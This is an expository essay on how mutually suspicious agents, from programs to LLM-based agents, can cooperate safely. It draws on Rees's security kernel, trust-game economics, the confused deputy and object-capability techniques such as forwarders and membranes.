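# Safe cooperation among autonomous agents: assurance that working together will not endanger what each party values

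## What does an agent put at risk when it cooperates?

Safe cooperation is the problem of how independent parties can work together without endangering what each of them values. Computer scientists have studied it since at least the early 1970s, when many people's programs had come to run side by side on one shared machine. It matters again now that AI systems send email, move money and pass work to one another. The usual word for the parties is agents. An agent, in this sense, is a person, a program or an AI system that acts on its own and holds or controls resources. A resource is anything the agent values and can lose control of, such as data, money, access or computing time. Many agents act on behalf of someone else, and that person or organisation is the agent's principal. (Older computer science uses the word more narrowly: for Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information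 in Computer Systems*, a principal is whatever entity a computer system grants authorisations to, and so the unit that it can hold accountable.)

In *A Security Kernel Based on the Lambda-Calculus*, Rees (1996) argued that independent agents can cooperate only with some degree of security in place, because each needs assurance that the cooperation will not endanger its resources. Assurance here means grounds for believing this, such as a mechanism that makes the harm impossible, a prior check, an incentive for the partner to behave, or past experience with the partner.

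### Bart's sorting program

Rees illustrates the risk with two people, Bart and Lisa. Bart has written a program that sorts a list of numbers, and he gives it to Lisa, who has said she could use one. Lisa wants to sort credit card numbers, but she hesitates because the program might also do something else, such as email the list to Bart without her knowledge. Later in the memo, Rees gives code for a subtler version, in which the program stores a copy of the list in a memory cell that Bart can read, then sorts the numbers correctly and returns them. Lisa gets the sorted list she asked for and sees no sign that Bart has a copy.

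Lisa puts more than the list at risk. According to Rees, a program on the common operating systems of the mid-1990s took on all the privileges of whoever ran it. So Bart's program could have opened any file Lisa could open and sent any message she could send.

Lisa has no evidence against Bart, whom Rees calls a generous fellow. She is careful because of what the program could do, and Bart has his own reasons to be careful. Computer scientists call this mutual suspicion, meaning that each party protects itself against the other, whatever it thinks of the other's character.

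Agents that cooperate each contribute resources to a joint activity, and Rees counts energy, information, skills and equipment among these. To contribute a resource, an agent has to give up some control over it. Lisa, for example, cannot have her list sorted without letting the program read it. If the agent values the resource, giving up control is dangerous, because the resource may be harmed or used to cause harm. An agent would therefore like to dictate exactly how much control it gives up. Lisa would allow the program to read the list and return it in order, but to do nothing else with it.

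This argument assumes only that things can go wrong with a valued resource once its owner no longer fully controls it, which is hard to dispute. It doesn't require partners to be hostile or harm to be likely. But such a modest premise also limits what follows. Rees opens by claiming that each agent "needs" assurance, yet by the last step he writes that precise control is "desirable", which is a weaker claim because people often go ahead without a safeguard they find desirable.

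To get that control, Rees suggests using a trusted intermediary, a third party that both sides rely on to enforce the terms. The owner hands the resource to the intermediary, which then does what the recipient asks within the owner's restrictions. The intermediary can be a person or a computer. With a computer, the owner writes the restrictions as one program, the recipient writes the desired actions as another, and the machine runs the second within the limits of the first. In an operating system, this role belongs to the security kernel, a small core that mediates every access to protected resources.

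An intermediary shifts the need for trust but does not remove it. In the longer version of the example, Bart and Lisa share a machine owned by a third person, Marge, and both must trust her because she has full control over everything on it. Marge in turn trusts the manufacturer's software, the manufacturer trusts the chip factories, and Rees follows the chain down to the solid-state physicists. Using an intermediary is still worthwhile if a single intermediary is easier to examine than a long series of partners, which is one reason Rees wants the kernel to be small.

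### What Bart stands to lose

Lisa could try to settle her doubts by reading Bart's program before she runs it. She would need the source code, the human-readable form of the program, but Bart may not want to share it because it might contain passwords, trade secrets, copyrighted material or personal information. If he withholds it to protect himself, Lisa has to decide whether to run the program without being able to inspect it.

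Bart, who supplied the program, may also be at risk from the people who run it. If he has given the program access to something valuable of his own, everyone who runs it gets some indirect access to that thing. Rees gives an example elsewhere in the memo. An accounting office supplies its clients with two procedures, one for opening accounts and one for transferring money between them. If a client could forge an account and the transfer procedure accepted it, the client could move money that never existed from the forged account into a real one.

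In each of these cases, both parties would gain if the cooperation went well. The simplest defence against an ordinary intruder is to keep it out, but here that would mean giving up the gain. If Lisa keeps Bart's program out, for example, her list stays unsorted.

### Four kinds of loss

Rees does not classify the losses, but the examples scattered through his memo fall into four kinds.

Damage leaves the resource worse than it was. Rees's example is a program, buggy or malevolent, that overwrites important files. The owner will usually find out eventually, and can recover if a copy exists. Damage can also be subtler in Scheme, the programming language Rees worked in, because a program that Lisa calls can return to her own program twice. If her program's next step is an action she meant to perform once, the action happens twice unless she foresaw the possibility.

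Disclosure is Lisa's original fear. Unlike damage, it leaves her list intact and in the right order. She may never learn that Bart has a copy, and if she does, she can't make him forget the numbers. A backup protects her against damage but not disclosure.

The third kind is misuse against others. Rees gives the example of a computer-controlled robot arm, which could injure anyone standing too close. The arm may be undamaged, so on a narrow view its owner has lost nothing, while the injured person was never party to the arrangement. The owner may still be blamed later. Rees asks which agent is responsible when one runs another's program and something goes wrong, but he leaves the question open.

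Exhaustion means running out of the resources needed to do anything else. A program that never stops, or that takes up all the available memory, can make Lisa's machine useless to her without touching her files or revealing her secrets. She needs some way to halt the program, such as an abort key or a time limit. Memory is harder to ration than time. A program's remaining allowance shrinks as it takes up memory and has to grow again whenever the system reclaims some, so the system must track whose allowance each piece of memory belongs to. Rees admits that his own system fell short in limiting resource use. It divided processor time according to the number of threads (parallel strands of execution) each user had running, so a user could take over the processor by starting a great many of them.

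Computer security specialists in the 1970s had names for three of these: unauthorised modification, unauthorised release, and denial of use. They had no separate category for harm to outsiders. By "unauthorised" they meant against the wishes of the person who controls the information, and a partnership can harm outsiders without going against the wishes of any of its members.

### Seven levels of protection

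How much protection an agent needs depends on how closely it wants to work with the other side. Graham and Denning, writing in 1972, distinguished at least seven levels at which a computer system might have to provide it, each more difficult to build than the one before:

1. Complete isolation, with no sharing at all.
2. Sharing copies of programs or data files.
3. Sharing the originals.
4. Sharing whole programming systems or subsystems (a subsystem being a program together with the data it manages).
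5. Cooperation between mutually suspicious subsystems, as when one party uses another's proprietary program.
6. Memoryless subsystems, which keep no secret record of the work they have done.
7. Certified subsystems, whose correctness somebody has fully validated in advance.

The example for the sixth level is a service that computes income tax. It has to record its customers' use for billing, but it must not secretly store what they earn.

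The levels are ordered by how hard they are to build, and the easiest is also the safest. Two completely isolated programs can neither hurt nor help each other. Each later level allows more cooperation and creates more ways to lose something. If Lisa shares a copy of a file, she discloses its contents, but damage to the copy cannot affect her original. If she shares the original, her partner's mistakes can damage it.

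Mutually suspicious cooperation is level five, for which Schroeder (1972), in *Cooperation of Mutually Suspicious Subsystems in a Computer Utility*, designed hardware that protects two subsystems from each other while they take part in a single computation. Level-five protection would give Bart and Lisa much of what they want by keeping Bart's program out of Lisa's other files and preventing Lisa from seeing how the program works. Lisa's particular fear, that the program will keep a copy of the credit card numbers she gives it, belongs one level higher. The program has to see the numbers to sort them, so protecting her other files does not stop it from copying them. Only a memoryless program would give her what she wants, and Graham and Denning rank that as harder to build.

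This scale has no separate level for resource exhaustion. A program can respect every boundary, record nothing, and still run forever. The seventh level would rule this out if "correct" includes finishing the job in reasonable time and space, but then preventing exhaustion depends entirely on the people who validate the program.

Rees describes two ways Lisa could run the program safely. She can run it under a supervisor, such as his small kernel W7, that withholds dangerous operations like sending mail. Or she can refuse to run it unless it has been checked beforehand and carries a certificate of safety that she recognises.

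### Agents built on language models

Bart's program is a fixed text that does the same thing each time it sorts the same list. A language-model agent, by contrast, is an AI system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, define it by a loop in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that each action is a tool call, which specifies an operation, such as sending an email or transferring funds, and its details. Nobody fixes the sequence of calls in advance, because it depends on how the model works through its input, which can include documents and messages from unvetted sources. Such agents also delegate. One agent hands a task, with some authority, to another, which may hand part of it on again.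 Ordinary mistakes can therefore do more harm. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, point out that people can usually catch and correct a false statement from a chatbot, whereas the same error in an agent with access to a bank account may become an action that is difficult to reverse. Rees's wish to dictate the exact extent of control also becomes harder to satisfy. Someone who asks an agent to plan a trip wants it to work out the steps itself, but, in the words of *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), "it should not invent new authority." Businesses have so far been cautious. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, report that organisations seldom connected their agents to one another by design, and that those which put agents in front of customers gave them narrow tasks and strict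 limits.

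## Is assurance really needed before agents will cooperate?

Rees's claim that each agent "needs" assurance has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, agents cooperate only if they have grounds for believing that their resources are safe. On the weak reading, they may well cooperate without such grounds, but their assurance determines how much cooperation is worthwhile, and with which partners. A single clear case of people knowingly handing something over unprotected would refute the strong claim. Supporting the weak claim requires showing that cooperation is worthwhile more often as protection improves.

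The strong claim that agents need assurance before they will cooperate becomes trivially true if any hopeful feeling about a partner counts as assurance, because everyone who cooperates would then have it by definition. A fair test is whether people still cooperate when they have no mechanism, check, incentive or past experience with the partner to go on.

### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose an agent gains G if a joint task goes well and loses L if the partner harms it, and the probability of harm is p. Suppose also that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result. Staying out is worth nothing. Cooperating brings G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so it is the better choice when

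(1 − p)G > pL.

Multiplying out the left side gives G − pG > pL, and moving pG to the right gives G > p(G + L). The agent should therefore cooperate when

p < G/(G + L).

Suppose a sorted list is worth 10 to Lisa and she would lose 990 if the credit card numbers leaked. She can tolerate a leak risk of up to 10/(10 + 990), or 1%. If something cuts her possible loss to 40, she can tolerate up to 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. She can then deal with people up to twenty times as likely to cheat her, even though Bart is no more honest than before.

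Game theorists usually model the decision in much this way. According to *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, their models assume that a person predicts how the other side will respond and then compares the value of trusting with the status quo. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) quotes a similar definition, in which we trust someone when we think he is likely enough to help us, or at least not hurt us, that we would consider cooperating with him.

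A safeguard can lower p, lower L, or compensate the agent for L. Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* lists five defence strategies, most of which fit this scheme. Excluding bad actors lowers p, as does punishing them, because punishment deters attempts. Restricting what a partner can do and being able to undo the damage both lower L. The fifth strategy, isolation, removes both the risk and the gain from cooperating.

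With compensation, the harm still happens, but somebody else pays for it. If Bart leaves a deposit of 950 that Lisa keeps when the numbers leak, her net loss falls from 990 to 40, and she can again tolerate a 20% risk. A court award or an insurance payment would reduce her loss in the same way. But this only works if the payer has the money and hands it over, and if money can make up for what she lost.

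Safeguards also cost money. Suppose one costs 6 and removes the risk entirely, with L still at 990. If p is 0.5%, Lisa gains 5 on average without the safeguard and 4 with it, so she is better off not paying for it. If p is 2%, she loses 10 on average without the safeguard but still gains 4 with it, so she will cooperate only if she has it.

The formula is only a rough guide for real agents. Lisa may be unable to survive a loss of 990, in which case she should insist on a risk well below 1%. She may have little idea what p is. And p will probably change with the stakes, since a longer list of card numbers is more tempting to steal.

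### Will the partner join in?

So far Lisa has worried about what a partner might do to her. In the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau, the worry is that a partner will leave. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the story to explain why states that all want peace may still fail to keep it.

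Two hunters must each choose between hunting a stag and catching a rabbit. Each gets 4 if both hunt the stag, 0 if he hunts it alone, and 3 if he catches a rabbit, whatever the other does. If the other hunts the stag with probability q, hunting it too is worth 4q on average, which is more than 3 only when q is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the other is 70% likely to hunt the stag should therefore catch a rabbit, although both would prefer to hunt the stag together.

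According to Jervis, a hunter might doubt his friend because the friend may not understand the situation, may lose control when he sees a rabbit, or may doubt some third member of the party. If the hunter voices his doubt, the others expect him to leave and become more likely to leave themselves. So asking for assurance can destroy the confidence that cooperation depended on.

Economists call this the assurance game, after Sen (1967), whose *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* contrasted an "assurance problem" with an "isolation paradox". *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) sets out the difference. In the assurance problem, each player does best by cooperating if all the others cooperate, but not otherwise. In the isolation paradox, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although they would all prefer everyone to cooperate. With two players,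 the isolation paradox is the prisoner's dilemma.

Assurance about the others solves only the first of these problems. A player in the isolation paradox who is certain that everyone else will cooperate still gains by defecting, so cooperation makes sense for him only if somebody changes the payoffs. Even in the assurance problem, a player needs a lot of confidence in each of the others when the group is large. If the stag hunt needs ten other hunters who decide independently, each must be about 97% likely to turn up for the chance that all ten do to exceed 3/4.

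Sen's players want assurance that the others will join in, while Rees's agents want assurance that joining in will not endanger their resources. An agent can have either without the other. Bart's program can sort Lisa's data and still copy the credit card numbers. A hunter whose friend deserts him wastes his day but keeps what he owns. Similarly, Lisa could make her data completely safe from Bart's program and still have no sorted list if Bart never sent the program.

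Protection against loss does make it easier to rely on a partner turning up. Suppose a hunter who waits alone gets 2 instead of 0, perhaps because the village feeds him. Going for the stag is now worth 4q + 2(1 − q), where q is the chance that his partner turns up. This exceeds the 3 he would get from the rabbit once q is above 1/2. According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives such problems most strongly. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today is likely to take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, whereas a well-fed one can risk waiting to see whether they turn up.

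Jervis finds the same pattern among states. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent. It was an island with stable politics and would have time to stop an aggressor after the aggressor's intentions became clear. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would be in grave danger by then. It therefore wanted a tight system that regulated most disputes, and it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Britain rejected that claim and preferred a looser arrangement.

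Austria's policy also shows how one party's protection can threaten another. Jervis calls this the security dilemma, in which many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened any state whose coast it could raid or whose trade it could cut off. A householder, by contrast, can put bars on his windows without threatening his neighbors.

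Assurance can therefore help or hinder cooperation depending on how an agent gets it. A supervisor program that stops Bart's code from sending email is much like bars on a window, since it does no harm to Bart if he is honest. If Lisa instead demanded the power to wipe Bart's computer whenever she suspected him, she would feel safer, but Bart would have a good reason not to cooperate. Jervis thinks the best situation is when each side loses little if the other cheats but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation breaks down, because neither can then use its own safety to threaten the other.

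### Living without safeguards

Ordinary computer users are familiar evidence against the strong claim that agents need assurance before they will cooperate. They ran other people's programs with full privileges and mostly came to no harm. Rees called it "remarkable that we get by without secure cooperation". He thought users got by because they greatly trusted the people who wrote their programs, and that they could do so because computers were isolated from one another. If Bart's program copied Lisa's numbers on an isolated machine, it could not send them back to him. Vandalism was still possible, but Rees thought it was not very rewarding and was hard to do without leaving a trace. Seriously harmful accidents were rare.

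Under this explanation, part of Rees's claim still holds, because isolation kept p low even though nobody had designed it as a safeguard. We can test the explanation by checking whether users either demanded much better protection or ran fewer strangers' programs once networks had connected the machines.

Neither happened on a large scale, judging by Lampson, who wrote when half a billion people were on the internet. He thought a determined and competent attacker could destroy most of the information on almost any computer, or steal it from any computer on a network. Yet people's machines ran code from many sources, usually without their knowledge when it came from a web page. In his view, people judge from experience how little security they can get away with. Because there had been little damage, they decided they didn't need much. Vendors learned that customers would complain about poor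 security but would not give up much money, convenience or features to improve it. The only really successful products were firewalls and antivirus programs, which were designed to need no setup by users.

Lampson does not think these people were foolish. He says practical security balances the cost of protection against the risk of loss, which is the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by its probability. Safe deposit boxes protect valuables against determined thieves, but they are expensive and inconvenient, so people use them only for things they seldom need and could not easily replace. At home, people rely on locks to stop casual intruders and on the police to catch enough burglars to make burglary unattractive. Lampson says avoiding mistakes is more important in national security, where the stakes are much higher and no police or courts can punish the attacker.

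This fits the weak claim well. It counts against the strong claim less than it first seems to, because people who skip safeguards in a town with a working police force still get some assurance from the threat of punishment.

Experience is also a poor guide to rare, large losses. In Lisa's case, G is 10, L is 990 and the tolerable risk is 1%. If the true risk is 2% each time, she still has about a 36% chance of getting through fifty dealings unharmed, and she would then naturally conclude that she had been right to trust. She may not learn otherwise from other people's experience either, since Lampson reports that most victims of security failures never make them public, for fear of embarrassment.

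### Money sent to strangers

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) describes an experiment that ruled out reputation from repeated play, contracts and the threat of punishment. According to EconPort's online summary, the experimenters paired 64 University of Minnesota students and gave each of them $10. In each pair, the first mover could send any part of the $10 to an anonymous stranger in another room. The experimenters tripled whatever the first mover sent, and the second mover decided how much to return. Each pair played once, and a double-blind procedure kept every decision anonymous. A second mover who cares only about money will return nothing, and a first mover who foresees this will send nothing.

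Thirty of the 32 first movers sent money. They sent $5.16 on average, and five sent the full $10. Of the 28 second movers whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and twelve returned more than their partner had sent. On average, the first movers lost about 50 cents.

The risk threshold helps explain why the first movers lost money. If an honest partner returns half of the tripled money, a first mover who sends $10 gets back $15. That is a gain of $5 against a possible loss of $10, so the first mover should tolerate a risk of up to one in three. But 43% of those second movers returned next to nothing. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that first movers have lost money on average in many later experiments, and conclude that people who saw trust purely as an investment would keep making bad investments.

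Berg and her colleagues ran a second version with 28 pairs, in which everyone first read a summary of what the earlier 32 pairs had done. The first movers sent slightly more, $5.36 on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 24 second movers whose partners had sent more than $1, only six (25%) returned $1 or nothing, which is below the one-in-three threshold. The first movers now made an average profit of $1.10. The evidence for the higher returns is fairly weak (significant only at the 10% level), but it suggests that shared knowledge of how a group has behaved can make dealing without protection more worthwhile, even when nobody knows anything about their particular partner.

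Later researchers have repeated the experiment many times. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On the figures that Kovacs and colleagues give for this meta-analysis, first movers sent 50% of their money on average and second movers returned 37% of what was available to them. Kovacs and colleagues ran the game themselves with 7,236 people in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the USA, using samples representative of each country's adult population. Their first movers sent 60% and their second movers returned 34%. (The second movers could also return money from their own initial endowment, so this figure is not directly comparable with experiments in which they could return only what they had received.)

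The amounts vary with the setting. In *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, first movers in two experiments sent only 29% and 38% of their money, and got back 60% and 47% of what they sent. Participants in the field experiments of *Prosocial Behavior and Subjective Insecurity in Violent Contexts* sent 46% on average, close to the usual range despite the violence around them.

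Kovacs and colleagues found that people sent more money if they expected more back, and less if they disliked risk. But the best predictor was how much the same person gave in a separate game where the recipient could not return anything, which alone accounted for 13% of the variation in the amounts sent. Some of what looks like trust in these experiments is therefore generosity, and a generous person doesn't need assurance of getting the money back.

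This experiment contradicts the strong claim. The first movers had no mechanism, check, incentive or past experience with the partner to rely on, and nearly all of them still sent money. But the experimenters had limited each person's possible loss to the $10 they had just been given, and nobody handed over a secret or access to a bank account. The experimenters also acted as a trusted intermediary that would triple the money and deliver it. The first movers put about half of a small stake at risk, which is weak evidence of whether they would hand a stranger something whose loss would seriously harm them.

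The experiment also puts the two sides' interests in conflict, since every dollar the second mover returns is a dollar less for him. In a meta-analysis of studies on trust and cooperation, Balliet and Van Lange found support for the view that trust matters only when interests conflict. If that is right, partners who have nothing to gain by harming each other can cooperate without thinking much about trust.

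### When repeated dealing is enough

People who deal with each other repeatedly often have an incentive to behave well that the anonymous students lacked. Jervis writes that defecting is the only rational choice in a single prisoner's dilemma. If the same players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, each could lose future gains by cheating, and the game becomes more like a stag hunt, in which a player who expects the other to cooperate does best to cooperate too.

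The strength of this incentive depends on what the partner could gain by cheating once. Suppose each honest dealing with Lisa is worth 10 to Bart, and he could gain 40 by cheating her, after which she would never deal with him again. If he cares as much about later gains as about present ones, he gains more by being honest if he expects more than four dealings, counting the current one. If he could gain 990 by cheating, he would have to expect more than 99 dealings. So a long relationship may protect Lisa in small transactions but not in large ones.

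One remedy, which Jervis takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling, is to break a large transaction into a series of smaller ones. After each step both sides can see whether the other has kept its word, and neither loses much if the other cheats. Jervis thinks wars between states content with the status quo would be much more common if international politics were not usually a series of small transactions. Inspection also helps by giving early warning. But neither method can guarantee a partner's future conduct, because leaders can change their minds and cannot bind their successors.

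Reputation extends the incentive to people who have never met. If Bart cheats Lisa and others hear of it, he loses their business as well as hers. His reputation can therefore partly replace a security mechanism, and Lisa only has to ask around to learn it.

Bart's incentive to be honest disappears in one-off dealings that nobody else hears about, because he has no future business to lose. It also weakens when both sides know which dealing will be their last. Bart has no reason to be honest in that one, so Lisa should refuse it. He then has nothing to lose by cheating in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier dealing.

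Easily obtained new identities cause a different problem, which Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied on the internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Someone who can change names freely can cheat, drop the old name and come back as a newcomer. If the community treats newcomers well, he has lost nothing. Its members can deter him by treating every newcomer badly until he has "paid his dues", so that starting again puts him at a disadvantage, but honest newcomers then suffer too. Friedman and Resnick modelled a large population whose members meet at random, have finite lives, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. They proved that no stable pattern of behaviour in this model can sustain significantly more cooperation than making newcomers pay dues.

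Reputation works by punishing people after someone notices the harm they did. It is a poor defence against secret copying, since Lisa may go on recommending Bart's program to her friends without knowing about the copying. Even if she finds out and warns them, ruining Bart's reputation will not undo the leak.

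## How can a partner be given only the access the joint task needs?

Repeated dealing and reputation give a partner reasons to behave well. Another approach is to limit what the partner can do, so that dishonesty or a mistake does little harm. Under the principle of least authority, a program gets only the authority its task needs. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) explains why this principle is hard to follow in conventional systems. Connecting two programs so they can cooperate usually also lets each interfere with the other, and isolating them to prevent interference prevents cooperation too.

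Miller's example is the card game Solitaire. It needs some processor time and memory, a window to draw in, the player's clicks, and one file to save the score in. In 2006 the widely used operating systems still gave every program the full authority of its user, as in Rees's day. Solitaire could delete any file the player could delete, or search the player's email for information to sell. This matters even if the game's author is honest, since an attacker who exploits a flaw in the game gains the same authority.

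The player could instead run the game as an applet, which has almost no access to the rest of the machine, but then it couldn't save the score. As a compromise, some systems let the user list in advance what a program could access. Miller objects that users often can't write such a list, because a program's needs change as it runs. Nobody knows which file Solitaire needs until the player picks one. He therefore wants access to come with the request, so that picking a file gives the game access to that file and nothing else.

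### Domains, access lists and capabilities

A running program's protection domain is everything it can reach directly. According to Rees, a domain typically contains areas of memory, files and devices, and sometimes entry points to programs in other domains. In 1972, Schroeder used domains in an extension to the Multics operating system to deal with mutual suspicion. If Lisa's program calls Bart's under such a scheme, the machine switches to Bart's domain for the call and back to Lisa's afterwards. Bart's program can use its own resources and the inputs Lisa passed, but not her other files. Lisa's program can enter Bart's domain only at the entry point he provided, so it can't read his data or skip his checks. Schroeder did not try to stop Bart's program from keeping Lisa's inputs, which he thought very difficult to prevent by purely technical means.

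Someone still has to decide what each domain contains, and the system has to record the decision. Lampson described the record as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the operations that user or program may perform on that resource.

An access list stores one column of this table with the resource it describes. When a program requests a file by name, the system identifies the user the program is running for and looks for that user on the file's list. A capability system stores the rows instead, so each program holds its own collection of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it.

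Lampson described several ways in which the two methods protect differently. They can look equivalent because both record the same table, and Miller says that people often misread Lampson as claiming that they are.

Miller illustrates one difference with two Unix commands that copy a file:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two names to the program `cp`, which then has to find and open the files itself. To do this for any names the user might type, it needs access to all of the user's files.
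- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the shell, the program that reads the user's commands, open both files first. The shell then passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are small numbers that stand for the open files. `cat` needs no other access to the file system.

Ordinary Unix runs both `cat` and `cp` with all of the user's authority. But an operating system could take nearly all of that authority away from `cat` and it would still copy the file, whereas `cp` would stop working.

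### The confused deputy

Excess authority is one danger of passing names around. Norm Hardy described another in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of a compiler at a company that sold computing time. (A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run.) The trouble arose as follows:

1. The company wanted statistics on how people used the programming language. It gave the compiler permission to write in a system directory, where the compiler kept a statistics file.
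2. The company also kept its billing records in that directory. Customers had no permission to write there.
3. The compiler let each customer name a file to receive debugging output.
4. One customer typed the name of the billing file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered the whole directory, and opened the file.
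6. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

Every access check in this story returned the correct result. The compiler was acting for two parties, the customer and the company, but its request to open the file contained only a name, with nothing to show that the customer had chosen the file and that the customer's permissions should therefore apply. The compiler is a confused deputy because the customer got it to use the company's authority for something the customer had no right to do.

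The company could have made the compiler check whether the customer was allowed to write to the file. But then the author of every program that acts for two parties would have to remember to include the right check everywhere the program opens a file.

In a capability system, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The compiler uses that capability to write debugging output and the company's capability to write statistics. A customer with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it, and can't make the compiler write to it by typing its name. Miller credits Hardy with first explaining why a reference has to carry its permission with it.

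Capabilities do not rule out every mistake of this kind. The compiler's author could still use the wrong capability by accident. The ambiguity also returns if a program accepts a name from a customer and looks it up among its own capabilities.

### How a program comes to hold a reference

The object-capability model applies this idea to everything inside a program. An object here is a piece of code together with the references it holds. It can affect other objects only by sending them messages, and only if it has a reference to them. To find out what an object could do, we therefore need to know which references it could come to hold. Miller uses the names Alice, Bob and Carol for objects, and lists four ways in which Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol:

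- Initial conditions: Bob already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
- Parenthood: Bob creates Carol, and at that moment holds the only reference to her.
- Endowment: Alice holds a reference to Carol and creates Bob with a copy of it.
- Introduction: Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message containing her reference to Carol.

Two groups of objects with no references between them can therefore never become connected, because no object can introduce them. If a single object links the groups, any further connection depends on how that object behaves.

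The model works only if the programming language rules out all other routes. Objects must not be able to make up a reference from a number, as they can in C++, or read another object's private state. They also must not share changeable global variables, which let objects in standard Java communicate without holding references to each other.

Rees built his security kernel, W7, on the same principle. It consists of the lambda calculus, a small formal system for defining and applying functions, with a few additions such as memory cells and access to hardware. Its basic unit is the procedure, a program joined to the environment it was created in. An environment is a list of names and the things they refer to. A running procedure can use only what is in its own environment and what the caller passes to it, so it can't reach the rest of the caller's environment. The caller can run the procedure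 but can't reach the things inside it.

Controlling access then means deciding what to put in each environment. When Marge sets up her machine for Bart and Lisa, she gives Bart the standard utilities, his own keyboard and display, and a shared directory where users can publish procedures. She leaves out Lisa's keyboard and display. No name in Bart's environment refers to Lisa's keyboard, so he can't read what she types, and Marge doesn't have to write a rule forbidding it.

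W7 also protects the accounting office from earlier in Rees's memo, whose clients might forge an account and transfer money out of it. The office uses two matching procedures, a sealer and an unsealer. The procedure that creates accounts seals each one in a capsule, and the transfer procedure accepts only capsules that the unsealer can open, so it rejects forged accounts. Rees argued that the kernel had to provide sealing directly. If accounts were ordinary procedures, the office could test one only by calling it, and a client with a genuine account could build a fake that passed every test by forwarding each call to the genuine one.

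### Permission and authority

Suppose Alice has permission to write to a file and Bob does not. If Alice writes whatever text Bob sends her, Bob can change the file too. In Miller's terms, Bob has authority to write to the file but no permission. Permission covers what a program can access directly, while authority covers all the effects it can cause, directly or through others.

A resource's owner can judge how much is at risk only from authority, which is much harder to work out than permissions. A system can look up current permissions in its records, but Bob's eventual authority depends on how every program between him and the file will behave, which nobody can calculate in general.

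Miller describes two ways to estimate the access a partner could gain, neither of which underestimates it. The simpler one assumes that every program will pass on everything it can, which makes many safe arrangements look dangerous. The other uses the known behaviour of a few programs and assumes the worst about the rest. Owners who put a small program of their own between a partner and a resource need the second method, because the first ignores the limits that program imposes.

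### Letting Bob spend 20

Now suppose Alice and Bob are people, and Alice wants Bob's shopping program to spend up to 20 of the 1,000 in her account. If she gives the program a reference to the account, it can take everything. Instead, she creates a forwarder, a small program that holds the reference and passes on only some requests. Giving a partner only part of one's own authority is called attenuation.

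The forwarder has an allowance that starts at 20 and a switch that starts on. It accepts only withdrawal requests. When one arrives, it checks that the switch is on and that the amount is positive and no greater than the allowance. If so, it subtracts the amount from the allowance and sends the withdrawal to the account. Alice gives Bob's program a reference to the forwarder and keeps control of the switch.

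| Message | What the forwarder does | Allowance | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's program requests 15 | Sends the account a withdrawal of 15 | 5 | 985 |
| Bob's program requests 10 | Refuses, because 10 exceeds the allowance | 5 | 985 |
| Bob's program requests 3 | Sends the account a withdrawal of 3 | 2 | 982 |
| Alice turns off the switch | Nothing | 2 | 982 |
| Bob's program requests 2 | Refuses, because the switch is off | 2 | 982 |

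Bob's program has permission to send messages to the forwarder, but never to use the account itself. It keeps that permission after Alice turns off the switch, but its authority starts as the power to withdraw 20 in total and ends as nothing. If Bob passes his reference to a friend, the friend can spend Alice's money too, but they share one allowance, and Alice's switch cuts off both of them.

Limiting access can make Alice much more willing to cooperate. Suppose the shopping is worth 5 to her. With all 1,000 at stake, she should accept at most a 5/1,005 risk of theft, or about 0.5%. With 20 at stake, she can accept a risk of up to 5/25, or 20%.

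Alice now depends on the forwarder's code being correct. If she had forgotten to check that the amount is positive, Bob's program could request −50. That is less than 20, so it would pass the other check, and subtracting it would raise the allowance to 70. But the forwarder is only a few lines long, so Alice can review it far more easily than she could review Bob's program.

The switch comes from the caretaker pattern, which Redell described in 1974. The pattern works as long as the resource behind it never gives out a direct reference to itself. Suppose Alice also lets her forwarder pass on requests for account statements, and each statement contains a reference to the account so that customers can query an entry. Bob's program can then request a statement, take the reference from it, and withdraw the remaining 982 without going through the forwarder.

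A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that passes through it. When the account returns a statement, the membrane gives Bob's program a new forwarder for it. If the program requests the account through this forwarder, it gets another forwarder instead of a direct reference. All the forwarders check the same switch and, in Alice's case, the same allowance.

The membrane also wraps references going the other way. Otherwise Bob's program could send the account a reference to a mailbox, and the account could put a direct reference to itself in the mailbox. Numbers and text pass through unwrapped, because Alice can't take back information that Bob has already read.

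### Can capabilities be taken back?

Chander, Dean and Mitchell objected in 2001 that capabilities are trivial to delegate and infeasible to revoke. Miller and Shapiro reply in *Paradigm Regained* that this argument covers only permissions. If only permissions count, Alice has revoked nothing, because Bob's program keeps its reference to the forwarder. But the program can no longer spend her money, which is what she wanted to stop.

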